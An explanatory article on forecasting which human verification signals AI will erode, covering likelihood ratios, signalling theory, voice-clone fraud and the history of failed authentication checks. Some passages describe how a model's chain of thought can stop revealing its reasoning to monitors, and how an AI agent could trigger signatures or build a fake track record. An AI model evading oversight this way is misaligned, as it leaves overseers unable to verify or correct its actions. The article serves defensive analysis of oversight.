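# Forecasting which human verification signals AI will make unreliable for oversight

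## What a verification signal is and how its reliability is measured

A verification signal is something observable that a person or institution takes as evidence of a fact it cannot see directly, such as who is speaking on a telephone line or why a computer program acted as it did. Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching, approving, correcting or stopping AI systems and the people who operate them. Overseers can seldom inspect the facts themselves, so they rely on signals such as voices, faces, documents and explanations. AI makes many of these easy to imitate. Erosion is the loss of a signal's power to separate genuine cases from fake or misleading ones. Forecasting erosion means estimating which signals will lose that power, and when.

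Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to pay suppliers, and an officer supervises it. The agent proposes a large transfer to a new foreign account, gives its reasons in writing, and waits for approval. A two-page memo under the finance director's name describes the deal in detail. Then someone who sounds like the director calls and asks the officer to hurry. The officer cannot see the computation that produced the proposal, did not see anyone write the memo, and can identify the caller only by voice. Approving the payment means trusting the agent's stated reasons, the memo, and the voice as verification signals.

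Decisions of this kind have gone wrong even when no AI agent was involved. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources, describes a fraud against the Italian private bank Fideuram. Its chairman received what looked like a WhatsApp message from the chief executive of its parent company, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction; the fraudsters had cloned the lawyer's voice. The chairman told his finance department to make the transfers, and Fideuram lost €95 million, of which about €36 million is still missing. In the United States, prosecutors have indicted three people whom they accuse of using AI to impersonate executives and attorneys, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million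 from companies*.

### Three kinds of claim

The officer's signals support different kinds of claims. Claims about presence concern who or what is at the other end, such as whether the caller is the finance director, or human at all. Voices and faces support these claims, as do small signs that the caller is human, such as a hesitation or a laugh.

Claims about knowledge or investment are about the person who produced a piece of work. A detailed memo suggests that its author understands the deal and spent an afternoon on it. Teachers draw similar inferences from essays, and employers do so from cover letters.

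Claims about an AI system concern what the system is doing and why. Many models produce a chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action, and overseers read it for signs of error or bad intent. Even when the text comes from the system the overseer thinks it comes from, it can give a misleading account of what drove the action.

Evidence can support one claim without settling the next. *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for expert witnesses in England and Wales, similarly treats where a trace came from and what a person did as separate questions. At Fideuram, the finance department acted on a real instruction from the real chairman. He would have passed even a perfect identity check, and the money would still have been sent, because the false claim came earlier, before he gave the instruction.

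### Error rates

A check that accepts or rejects people based on a signal can make two kinds of mistake. A false acceptance is when it accepts a fake, and a false rejection is when it rejects a genuine case. The fake pass rate is the share of fakes that the check accepts.

Automatic checks can usually reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. Voice-comparison software, for example, scores how similar two recordings are and accepts the pair if the score clears a threshold. A higher threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more genuine callers who have a cold or a bad line. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes accepted equals the percentage of genuine samples rejected. An EER of 5% means that at that threshold, 5% of fakes pass and 5% of genuine samples fail. At 50%, the detector does no better than chance. Researchers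 use the EER to compare detectors with a single number, but institutions often choose a different threshold because the two mistakes are seldom equally harmful.

The rate at which fakes pass a check depends on which fakes the testers used. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, which sets out rules from NIST, the US standards institute, for checking people's identity online, requires a biometric system to accept the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 attempts. It also recommends that the system reject the right person less than 5% of the time, and it doesn't allow voice comparison at all. The 1 in 10,000 limit applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own face or finger without trying to imitate anyone. For presentation attacks, where someone shows the sensor a fake such as a mask, NIST recommends a pass rate below 7%, a ceiling 700 times as high. A vendor that quotes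 only the zero-effort figure therefore reveals little about how well its system resists deliberate attacks.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Error rates become more useful to an overseer once combined into a likelihood ratio, which states how much more often a signal appears in genuine cases than in fake ones:

likelihood ratio = share of genuine cases that show the signal ÷ share of fakes that show it

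A signal with a ratio of 1 carries no information. A face check that exactly met NIST's figures would have a ratio of 9,500 against a zero-effort impostor (95% divided by 0.01%) and about 14 against a mask (95% divided by 7%).

The ratio does not give the probability that a case is genuine. That also depends on how common fakes were to begin with. The Forensic Science Regulator warns expert witnesses against confusing the two, an error lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. Bayes' rule makes the connection, and in the odds form explained in Arbital's *Bayes' rule* it takes one multiplication:

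prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Prior odds are the odds that the case is genuine before anyone looks at the signal, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

If 1 call in 1,000 to the officer is fake, the prior odds that a caller is genuine are 999 to 1. The officer listens, asks a question or two, and passes 98% of genuine calls. If 1% of fakes also pass, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 98, and the posterior odds are 999 × 98, or roughly 98,000 to 1. If voice cloning improves until 60% of fakes pass, the ratio falls to 98 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, and the posterior odds fall to about 1,600 to 1.

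| Out of 1,000,000 calls | If 1% of fakes pass | If 60% of fakes pass |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine calls that pass | 979,020 | 979,020 |
| Genuine calls turned away | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Fake calls that pass | 10 | 600 |
| Fake calls turned away | 990 | 400 |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 98 | 1.6 |
| Fakes among passed calls | about 1 in 98,000 | about 1 in 1,600 |

The figures for genuine calls are identical in both columns, so the real finance director gets through as easily as before and the officer's routine feels the same. A manager tracking the overall pass rate would see it move only from 97.90% to 97.96%. Yet a passed call is now 60 times as likely to be fake, and is not much safer than an unchecked call, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fake. A pass used to double the odds that a call was genuine 6.6 times, and now doubles them only 0.7 times. A failed check has kept more of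 its value, since it used to multiply the odds of a fake by about 50 and still multiplies them by 20, but people who approve payments mostly act on passes.

Cheap cloning is also likely to raise the share of calls that are fake, since more people will try it. If that share rises to 1 in 100 and 60% of fakes pass, about 1 in 160 of the calls that pass will be fake.

A simple count of mistakes would mislead the officer. Even the good version of the check makes 19,990 mistakes in a million calls, nearly all of them rejections of genuine callers, whereas approving every call would produce only 1,000. *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart, 2021) gives a general upper bound on the error rate. If a verifier reports accurate likelihood ratios and the user decides so as to minimise errors, the error rate cannot exceed the EER, the share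 of genuine cases or the share of fakes, whichever is smallest. Where fakes are rare, the error rate can therefore be tiny even if the verifier is poor at telling fakes from genuine cases.

The check is justified by the harm that mistakes do, which Brümmer and colleagues also include in their rule. The rule is to accept a case only if its likelihood ratio is at least the prior odds of a fake multiplied by the harm of a false acceptance relative to a false rejection. If the prior odds of a fake are about 1 to 1,000 and approving a fraudulent transfer does 10,000 times the harm of holding up an honest one, the officer needs a ratio of about 10. A pass with a ratio of 98 is well above that threshold, while one with a ratio of 1.6 is too weak to justify approval.

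Measured likelihood ratios for human listeners are nearer the unreliable end of the range. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of recordings came from the same speaker, using the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners answered "same" for 69% of pairs of real recordings of one person, 26% of pairs of different people with similar backgrounds, and 59% of pairs of a real recording and an AI clone of the same speaker. Dividing the first rate by each of the others gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 against a human impostor and about 1.2 against a clone. Listeners did not recognise the voice in most trials, so the figures fit a stranger or slight acquaintance better than a close colleague.

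Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, ran a similar test with 220 ordinary speakers, and listeners did much better on real voices. The median listener said "same" to every genuine pair and to only 11% of pairs of different but similar-sounding people, a ratio of 9. For clones the median was 83%, which brings the ratio back to 1.2. The studies found nearly the same performance on clones, despite very different results for how well people tell one human from another.

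Listeners do slightly better when asked whether a voice sounds human. In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues found that listeners called real voices real 67% of the time and mistook AI voices for real 39% of the time, a ratio of 1.7. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) similarly concludes from several listening studies that people can detect synthetic speech to some extent, but too inconsistently for listening to be a reliable test of authenticity.

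All such measurements can go out of date. NIST writes that, as threats evolve, the "ability to resist attacks typically degrades" for the tools people use to prove their identity. Setting a strict threshold does not prevent this. An institution can choose the threshold at which exactly 1% of the fakes in its test collection pass, but, as Brümmer and colleagues point out, nothing guarantees the same rate on new data. In one of their demonstrations, a speaker verifier was tested on a new set of very clean recordings. It separated same-speaker from different-speaker pairs almost perfectly, with an EER of about 0.1%, but a user would still have made more wrong decisions by relying on it than by ignoring it, because the likelihood ratios it reported no longer matched the recordings. Fakes from a new cloning tool are also unseen data, and the tool's makers are trying to get past the check.

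### Three ways to lose a signal

In the worked example, the signal becomes less reliable through deliberate faking. Genuine cases show the signal as often as before, but fakes show it increasingly often, so the ratio of the two rates falls towards 1. Faking at least involves a lie that an institution can try to detect, and the institution can also hire people to stage attacks and measure how many succeed.

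A signal can also stop being produced, which makes the check impossible even though nobody has fooled it. If the company moves approvals from telephone calls to text messages, the officer has no voice to judge. If the agent's supplier replaces it with a model that acts without writing readable reasons, there is no text to inspect. An institution that kept demanding the old signal would turn away nearly everyone, including genuine cases, and would probably drop the demand before long. This kind of loss tends to come from decisions about cost or convenience, made by people who may not know that an overseer relied on the signal.

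Honest use of AI can have the same effect by making everyone's work look alike. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of job applicants who have studied the job carefully send a specific, well-made letter, and 20% of those who haven't do so too, which gives such a letter a likelihood ratio of 4. If both groups draft with the same AI tool, the shares might rise to 95% and 90%, and the ratio would fall to 1.06. This could happen even if every applicant is truthful and has permission to use the tool. A detector of AI-written text would not restore the signal, because it would flag careful and careless applicants alike.

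## Listing the signals and finding what makes each one hard to fake

Forecasting erosion starts with listing the signals an institution relies on. People adopt many of these signals without deciding to, so it helps to work backwards from decisions. For example, the officer who approves supplier payments can review past approvals and list what would have led to a refusal, such as an unfamiliar voice, a vague memo, or reasons from the agent that didn't match the invoice.

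For each signal, the inventory records the decision it supports, the claim it certifies, the scarce resource that made it hard to fake, whether AI supplies that resource, and what evidence would remain if the signal failed. For the two-page memo under the finance director's name, the decision is whether to release the money, and the claim is that the director understands the deal and thinks it sound. The scarce resource was an afternoon of an informed person's time, but a language model can now produce a similar memo in a minute or so. If the officer stopped trusting memos, the contract and the supplier's payment history would remain.

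The scarce resource is the hardest entry to get right, and the forecast depends on it. Economists and cryptographers have each explained why some evidence is hard to fake.

### Signals that cost more to fake

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) argues that employers can use a qualification to tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. This can work even if the qualification teaches nothing useful, as long as getting it involves less money, time or unpleasantness for productive people.

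In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group only ½. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. Two conditions must then hold for education to sort the groups:

- The less productive stay away if 2 − *y* < 1, so *y* must be above 1.
- The more productive get educated if 2 − *y*/2 > 1, so *y* must be below 2.

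Any requirement between 1 and 2 units works. More generally, a signal separates two groups when the genuine type would gain overall from sending it and the fake would not. Economists call this the separating condition.

Spence also showed that a requirement can persist even when it doesn't help the employer tell productive applicants from unproductive ones. Suppose half the applicants are productive, and the employer assumes that anyone without the qualification is unproductive. If the requirement is below 0.5 units, everyone meets it, because skipping it would lower their pay by more than meeting it costs. The employer then never sees an unqualified applicant who might disprove the assumption, so the requirement stays. A compliance form that every team fills in, careful or not, may be a signal of this kind. Such a signal can go on the inventory with the scarce-resource column left blank,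 and AI can't erode it because it already carries no information.

Spence's applicants pay for their signal, but the finance director sends one at no cost by speaking. Biologists, who had used costly signalling to explain displays such as the peacock's tail, also had to explain how signals that cost the sender nothing could be honest. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) explains that later models showed honest signals need not be costly, because the potential cost of cheating can keep them honest. The inventory should therefore record what a faker would have to spend rather than the effort a genuine sender puts in, since a report that took a team three weeks may take someone else ten minutes to imitate.

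### Proofs of knowledge

Some tests are hard to fake because a person without the right knowledge can't pass them, however hard they try. Cryptographers have studied such tests since the 1980s. One party, the prover, tries to convince another, the verifier, that they know something, such as the solution to a hard puzzle. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes two properties a good test of this kind needs. Completeness means that a sincere prover can always convince the verifier. Validity means that the verifier can make the fake pass rate, the probability that an insincere prover succeeds, as small as desired.

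Repetition is the usual way to make a test hard to fake. Bellare and Goldreich (1992) note in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* that many protocols repeat a small test that an ignorant prover could pass with, say, probability one half. That prover has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten independent rounds. If genuine provers always pass, then passing all ten gives a likelihood ratio of 1,024. An oral examination works similarly, since a bluffer who may get through one question will rarely get through ten.

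Their definition also exposes a weakness in remote examinations. A prover "knows" whatever an efficient program could compute by questioning the prover and using the answers, regardless of what produces them. If the officer questions a manager by telephone while an AI system listens and suggests replies, the manager and the system together are the prover. Asking ten questions instead of one then helps much less, because a system that can answer the first can probably answer the rest. The test may still show that someone or something on the line understands the deal, but the officer wanted to know whether the manager does.

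### How AI changes the costs

Wojtowicz and DeDeo combine the two mechanisms in what they call mental proof, an observable action that certifies an unobservable fact about the performer's mind. Their main example is an apology. A good apology describes the harm accurately, which shows that the speaker understands it, and takes some thought, which shows that the speaker cares about the relationship. An apology fails if it gets the offence wrong or looks effortless.

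An incident report, in which a team explains what went wrong with a system, is much like an apology. Readers take its detail as evidence that the team understands the failure, and its thoroughness as evidence that the team took it seriously. A language model can supply both the detail and the appearance of thoroughness.

How much AI weakens a signal depends on whose effort it reduces. Wojtowicz and DeDeo contrast two cases. If AI lets a faker send the signal with as little effort as a genuine sender, the signal no longer separates them. If AI halves the effort for both, a difference remains and the signal keeps some power, though less can depend on it.

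To illustrate that last condition, suppose a team that has investigated an incident needs 2 hours to write a convincing report, and a team that hasn't needs 8 hours to make one up. A team writes the report only if being believed is worth more to it than the time it takes.

| | Cost after a real investigation | Cost without one | Rewards at which only the honest team writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2 hours | 8 hours | Between 2 and 8 hours' worth |
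| AI equalises the costs | 2 hours | 2 hours | None |
| AI halves both costs | 1 hour | 4 hours | Between 1 and 4 hours' worth |

If being believed is worth 6 hours of work, the report separates the teams before AI but fails to in both of the other cases. If the hours each team needs are halved, the report remains a usable signal only for decisions with less at stake. The institution could demand a report twice as thorough, which would bring the work back to 2 and 8 hours, but then the honest team would gain nothing from the tool.

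The signal can also fail when sending it has always taken both types the same effort. Suppose a visit to the site of an incident takes any team 5 hours. A team that wants to keep its customer would spend up to 8 hours to earn the customer's goodwill, while a team that plans to leave would spend up to 3, so only the first team visits. If a remote AI inspection takes 1 hour and customers accept it as equivalent, both teams will offer one, and the customer can no longer tell which team plans to stay.

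*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models the intermediate cases in more detail. Weaker applicants save more effort from AI than stronger ones, so they start using it for less demanding work. Over some range of quality, improving a letter can then take less effort for a weak applicant using AI than for a strong one writing without it. A slightly better letter no longer shows that an applicant is strong, and a strong applicant may need a much better one to stand out. The extra work can outweigh the time AI saves, even when employers still identify the strong applicants correctly. A signal can therefore stay accurate but take so much work that honest people would rather drop it.

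Evidence from hiring suggests that AI has seriously damaged written applications as a signal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that in applications written with a freelancing site's AI tool, more effort was associated with a weaker written signal.

### When some people are better at gaming

A two-type model leaves out something that matters in practice, which is that honest people differ in how well they present themselves. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give each person two hidden traits. One is the natural action, meaning what the person would do if nobody were judging. The other is gaming ability, meaning how far the person can or will push the result up when something depends on it. What the evaluator sees is a mixture:

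observed result = natural action + (manipulability × weight × gaming ability)

The weight is how strongly the evaluator's decision responds to the result. When the weight is zero, nobody has a reason to game the result, so it is accurate but unused. As the weight rises, a high score increasingly reflects gaming ability. *Muddled Information* (2019), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that showing people's actions to an additional audience can make those actions less informative to the existing one. For example, engineers who write frank incident notes for one another may write differently once a regulator starts grading the notes.

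Frankel and Kartik advise giving such data less weight than it seems to deserve. In their illustration, the right weight would be 1 if nobody changed their behavior in response to it. Because people do, the evaluator re-estimates and lowers the weight until it settles at 0.7, which is the weight the resulting data support. A lower weight of about 0.6 is the most accurate, because it gives people less reason to game. If gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action, then under their equations the average squared error is 30% of what it would be with no data at a weight of 0.7, and 27% at 0.6. The improvement is modest, and keeping the weight at 0.6 takes some discipline, because the cleaner data will then appear to justify about 0.75.

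Partial repairs carry a similar risk. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers) shows that making a metric somewhat harder to game can increase gaming where the metric sets a price, such as a wage or credit terms, because people start to trust it more. The paper finds no such effect where the metric only ranks people for a fixed number of places.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, a boost does harm only if it is uneven, since the evaluator could subtract one that everyone received equally. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, apply a similar model to AI-assisted pitches and conclude that the effect on accuracy depends on whether AI improves experts' pitches or non-experts' more. In their experiments, accuracy fell overall but rose for senders from non-English-speaking countries. The inventory should therefore note who gets the most help from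 AI. A tool that mainly corrects the English of competent engineers could make their reports more informative.

### What the signals rest on

Most oversight signals rest on one or more of six resources: human skill or effort, a bodily trait, a computation that has to be written out, a secret key, physical presence, or accumulated reputation. More capable AI directly threatens signals that rest on skill, on bodily traits sent over a network, or on written-out computation. An attacker usually has to bypass keys, presence and long-standing reputation rather than fake them, for instance by deceiving the person who holds the key.

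Skill and effort are the most exposed signals, because language models are built to supply both. This already affects volunteers who maintain free software. Writing a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, used to take enough work to deter people with nothing to contribute. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages over 300 projects, describes a rise in worthless AI-written pull requests and says that the code-hosting site GitHub now lets projects turn off pull requests entirely. Maintainers can recognize bad pull requests by reading them, but that takes time, and they had fewer to read when writing one took more work.

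A supervised work trial still works even though AI has plenty of the skill it tests, because someone is watching and the applicant can't use the AI. The resource that protects the trial is presence, so it doesn't contradict the claim that skill-based signals are in danger. In Vaccari's model, a trial can separate applicants whatever AI does to their letters, if it is long enough that a weak applicant would lose as much by taking it as they would gain by passing for a strong one. If the same questions were sent by email, only skill would protect the test. The inventory therefore needs a separate row for each way of delivering a test.

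Bodily traits looked safer because people can't easily change them. Spence kept the word "signal" for things that applicants can alter, such as education, and called fixed attributes "indices". A person's voice used to be close to an index. But listeners only have the sound that reaches them, and voice cloning lets anyone alter that sound without changing their body. The listening tests described earlier show how little evidence of identity a voice may now give a stranger. A fingerprint reader beside a guard is harder to fool. AI might help design a false print, but someone still has to make it and press it to the glass while the guard watches. As with the work trial, much of the protection comes from requiring the person to be physically present.

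A model's chain of thought is informative when the model can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, because the steps then have to appear where a monitor can read them. Similarly, most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, so the paper shows how they did it. The signal depends on limits to what the model can do without writing, and a more capable model may be able to do more. The signal can therefore weaken without anyone forging anything. Even in a difficult task, some parts may need little writing. Reconciling a year of supplier accounts may take pages of working, but changing one account number to a fraudster's takes almost none. An overseer should therefore ask whether the particular misbehaviour would need written steps, rather than relying on the difficulty of the overall job.

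Secret keys are harder to fake. A key is a long random number, so imitating its owner's writing or voice doesn't help anyone guess it, which is why keys are among the replacements for weaker signals. But a valid signature shows only that someone or something used the key. A fraudster can trick the owner into using it, much as the callers tricked Fideuram's chairman. An AI agent with control of the officer's laptop might also be able to trigger a signature without learning the key.

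AI also can't fake physical presence directly, because software can't walk into a room. But presence only shows that a particular person is there. A visitor could be repeating words heard through a hidden earpiece, so an observer who wants to know whose ideas the visitor is expressing needs further evidence, such as a search for devices. A fraudster can also pay a real person to turn up or trick someone into doing so.

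Reputation takes time to build, and an AI system can't produce a ten-year record in a week, but it can produce a lot of activity. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that an AI agent called Kai Gritun opened a GitHub account on 1 February 2026 and sent 103 pull requests to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers accepted several of them. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the agent then emailed a maintainer to offer its services, openly describing itself as an AI and citing its accepted work.

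That record was fair evidence that the agent could write working code. But people also take a long list of contributions as a sign that someone has spent years in a community and would hate to lose its trust, and two weeks of automated work isn't evidence of either. A count of past contributions is therefore a much weaker signal than a record of how long a known person has been answerable for them. Even an account's age is a limited safeguard, because an attacker can open a thousand accounts today and wait.

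### A worked inventory

The inventory below is for a company that uses AI agents to handle payments and write software. It lists an expert's review in a single row, although the review depends on both the skill to write a convincing assessment and the reviewer's professional reputation. AI can write the assessment, but it can't give the reviewer a reputation to lose, so a signed review should keep more of its value than an anonymous one. The argument that AI will make incident reports and expert reviews less reliable is based on theory and a comparison with job applications, which is weaker evidence than the direct tests of cloned voices.

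The last column is useful only if the fallback is hard to fake for a different reason than the original signal. A company that replaces voice calls with video calls, for example, still relies on a bodily trait sent as data.

| Signal | Decision it supports | Claim it certifies | What made faking costly | Does AI supply it? | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by voice call | Release a payment | The director is speaking and agrees | A voice nobody else had | Yes, from recordings | A call back to a known number |
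| Approval by video call | Restart a suspended agent | The manager is present and agrees | A live face and voice | Yes, because both arrive as data | Approval in person |
| Memo in a familiar style | Approve an unusual deal | The named author wrote it and understands the deal | Knowledge, time and personal habits of writing | Yes | The contract and payment history |
| Written incident report | Let a system resume work | The team found the cause and took it seriously | Skill and effort | Yes | System logs and a repeat of the failure under test |
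| Expert's written review | Deploy a new agent | A qualified person examined the evidence | Expertise, plus a reputation at risk | The text, but not the reputation | Questioning the reviewer in person |
| Answers to questions by phone | Give an operator more authority | The operator understands the system | Knowledge needed on the spot | Yes, if an assistant can listen in | The same questions in a supervised room |
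| Model's chain of thought | Allow a proposed action | The stated reasons drove the action | The need to write out difficult steps | Yes, where the model can work without writing | Records of what the agent did, and limits on what it may do |
| Digital signature | Accept a command to an agent | Someone with access to the key approved it | A secret number | No, but it can help deceive the key's owner | A delay before the command takes effect |
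| Two people in the control room | Change an agent's permissions | Two known employees took part | Physical presence | No, but it can mislead or prompt them | A record of the change, and the ability to undo it |
| Contributor's track record | Accept code without full review | The contributor is competent and answerable | Years of work under one name | The work, but not the years | Full review of each change |

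## The record of broken authentication factors

An inventory shows what makes each signal hard to fake, but not how long it will stay that way. One way to estimate this is to look at similar checks that have already failed. Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class and take a base rate from it before considering the details of the present case. Authentication factors, the evidence people give to prove who they are online or by telephone, make a suitable reference class because their histories are long and fairly well dated.

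Five authentication factors have failed publicly: knowledge questions, text-message codes, voiceprints, remote face or video checks, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Some of these failures had nothing to do with AI, but they still show how long institutions keep using a check after someone has beaten it.

### Knowledge questions and text-message codes

Banks were already using personal questions to verify customers in 1906, when William Hayden, a Baltimore banker, described the practice to the American Bankers Association. The questions worked because few strangers could find out a customer's mother's maiden name, but online records later removed that obstacle. In *Messin' with Texas* (2005), Griffith and Jakobsson used public records to work out the mother's maiden name of many Texans with certainty.

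Attackers can also guess the answers to security questions. *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau et al., 2015) studied the questions Google used for account recovery. With one guess, an attacker would get an English speaker's favourite food right 19.7% of the time. Meanwhile, 40% of English-speaking users in the United States couldn't recall their own answers when they needed them. If 60% of owners and 19.7% of attackers answer correctly, an owner is only about three times as likely as an attacker to give the correct answer, a likelihood ratio of about 3.

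The largest known failure of security questions came in 2015, when thieves used personal data stolen elsewhere to answer the US tax agency's questions and download people's tax records. By early 2016 the agency put the number of taxpayers affected at more than 700,000. In 2017, NIST stopped recognising such questions as a way of logging in. Its current standard also forbids websites to prompt users with questions on topics such as their first pet when they choose a password. Other institutions still rely on security questions. *ATO updates myGov linking process to combat fraud* (Tse, 2026) reports that the Australian Taxation Office now asks more of them when people link their tax records to a government account.

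Text-message codes spread among banks in the mid-2000s. The bank texts a short code to customers, who type it in to show that they have the phone. The code shows only that someone can read messages sent to that phone number. In 2010 security researchers found malware that copied the codes from infected phones, and in 2012 the security firms Check Point and Versafe reported that one gang had used such malware to steal about €36 million from some 30,000 European bank customers. Other thieves persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card. The FBI received 1,611 complaints about that fraud in 2021, with losses of more than $68 million.

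NIST has restricted text-message codes since 2017 but has not banned them. It now requires services that use them to offer an alternative, and advises checking for warning signs such as a recent SIM change. It has withdrawn a related method in which users compared two codes and tapped to approve a login. Attackers sent so many requests that some users approved one just to make them stop. An officer supervising AI agents could fail in a similar way when faced with a long queue of actions to approve.

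### CAPTCHAs

The search engine AltaVista began asking visitors to read distorted text in 1997, to stop programs from flooding it with web addresses. Von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford (2003), in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, turned the idea into a wager. They defined a CAPTCHA by two conditions:

- Most people can pass it.
- Any program that passes more often than a set rate could be converted into a solution to a problem that AI researchers agree is hard.

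Either nobody writes a program that can pass a CAPTCHA, in which case the test separates people from machines, or somebody does, in which case AI has advanced. CAPTCHA's inventors called this a win-win situation. Cryptographers justify a cipher in a similar way, by showing that anyone who breaks it must also have solved a hard mathematical problem. But cryptographers choose problems they expect to stay hard, whereas many researchers were trying to solve the problems behind CAPTCHAs.

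*Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) describes a program that read 92% of the images in a one-word CAPTCHA that Yahoo used and 33% in a harder version with several overlapping words. Goodfellow and colleagues at Google later built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs and found that it could also read 99.8% of the hardest distorted text in Google's own CAPTCHA. Google announced in December 2014 that it would stop relying on distorted text.

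People have never solved CAPTCHAs as well as the first condition suggests. In *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?*, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) gave each puzzle to three people, and all three agreed on only 71% of the text images. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve puzzles from popular websites and compared the results with published figures for programs. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) used software that solved every Google picture puzzle it attempted.

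| Year | Test | Machine success | Human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | One distorted word | 92% | Not measured |
| 2003 | Several overlapping words | 33% | Not measured |
| 2010 | Distorted text from many websites | Not measured | All three people agreed on 71% |
| 2014 | Google's hardest distorted text | 99.8% | Not measured |
| 2023 | Puzzles on popular websites | 85–100% | 50–85% |
| 2024 | Google's picture puzzles | 100% | Needed about as many puzzles as the program |

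The rows use different tests, so they don't form a single trend. The 2023 figures are the most informative because they cover people and programs on the same types of puzzle. If anything, programs passed slightly more often than people. As of 2026, general-purpose AI agents can operate a web browser, so a solved puzzle is almost no evidence that the visitor is human. Websites still show the puzzles, but much of the checking relies on other signals. Plesner and colleagues found that Google's system depends heavily on the visitor's cookies and browsing history.

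AI research did benefit from the wager, since the network that defeated the distorted text had been built to improve maps. Websites benefited less, because they lost a working test whenever researchers succeeded. The wager also didn't account for attackers paying people to solve the puzzles, which defeated the test without solving any AI problem. Motoyama and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, found businesses that paid people to solve puzzles all day and charged customers around $1 per thousand.

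### Voiceprints

A voiceprint system stores a numerical description of a customer's voice and compares later callers' voices with it. Nuance (2013), which sold the technology, announced in May 2013 that the wealth-management arm of the British bank Barclays had adopted it to replace security questions. Speech Technology's *Barclays Deploys Nuance Voice Biometrics Solution* describes Barclays as the first financial firm to make this its main check on callers. The software analyzed 20 or 30 seconds of ordinary conversation and signaled to the employee whether the voice matched.

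Other organizations soon adopted voice authentication too. The Australian Taxation Office had collected more than 30,000 voiceprints within a few months of starting in 2014, according to Biometric Update. HSBC announced voice recognition in February 2016 (Fortune, 2016), and Barclays later extended its system to all telephone-banking customers. Barclays' head of personal banking called each person's voice "as unique as a fingerprint", according to ITPro's *Barclays replaces passwords with voice authentication for telephone banking*, and many banks made the same comparison. Uniqueness protects a customer against strangers who call in their own voices, but not against someone who copies the customer's voice.

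In the first widely reported failure of voice authentication, a person fooled the system without AI. In May 2017 the BBC reporter Dan Simmons enrolled in HSBC's system, and his non-identical twin, Joe, phoned the bank and imitated him. The system rejected Joe seven times and accepted him on the eighth attempt. He could see balances and recent transactions but couldn't withdraw money. A colleague deliberately failed 20 times in 12 minutes and could still try again.

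Allowing many retries makes a weak check much weaker. If an imitator has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing at least once is 41% in five attempts, 57% in eight and 88% in twenty. NIST now requires biometric systems to impose delays after five failures in a row, or after ten if the system meets its requirements for detecting fakes.

HSBC replied that voice recognition had reduced fraud and was safer than PINs and passwords. That may well have been true, because most fraudsters in 2017 had neither help from a customer's twin nor voice-cloning software. The BBC also interviewed a founder of Lyrebird, a start-up developing software to copy a voice from a few minutes of speech. He acknowledged the implications for voice identification and said the company was holding back publication partly for that reason. Banks therefore had public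 notice of the threat almost six years before someone used a free tool to get into a bank account, but they continued to adopt voice recognition. *Chase Implementing Voice ID Passwords* (Anderson, 2018) reported in April 2018 that the US bank Chase would introduce it for credit-card customers.

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, got into his own account at the British bank Lloyds with a synthetic copy of his voice, made with a free service. The system rejected his first several attempts, and he also had to give his date of birth. Lloyds said it knew of no fraudster who had used a synthetic voice against its customers, and that its voice system was safer than knowledge questions. About three weeks later, a Guardian Australia journalist used AI-generated audio to get into his own account at Centrelink, the Australian welfare agency. He also needed his customer reference number,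 according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. By then 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million tax office customers had used voiceprints, Cyber Daily reported.

These tests proved that a synthetic voice could pass, but they didn't show how often. Each reporter attacked his own account, using his own personal details and as much of his own speech as he wanted. Politicians still took the tests seriously. Sherrod Brown, then chair of the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to six large banks to ask what they were doing about synthetic voices, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*.

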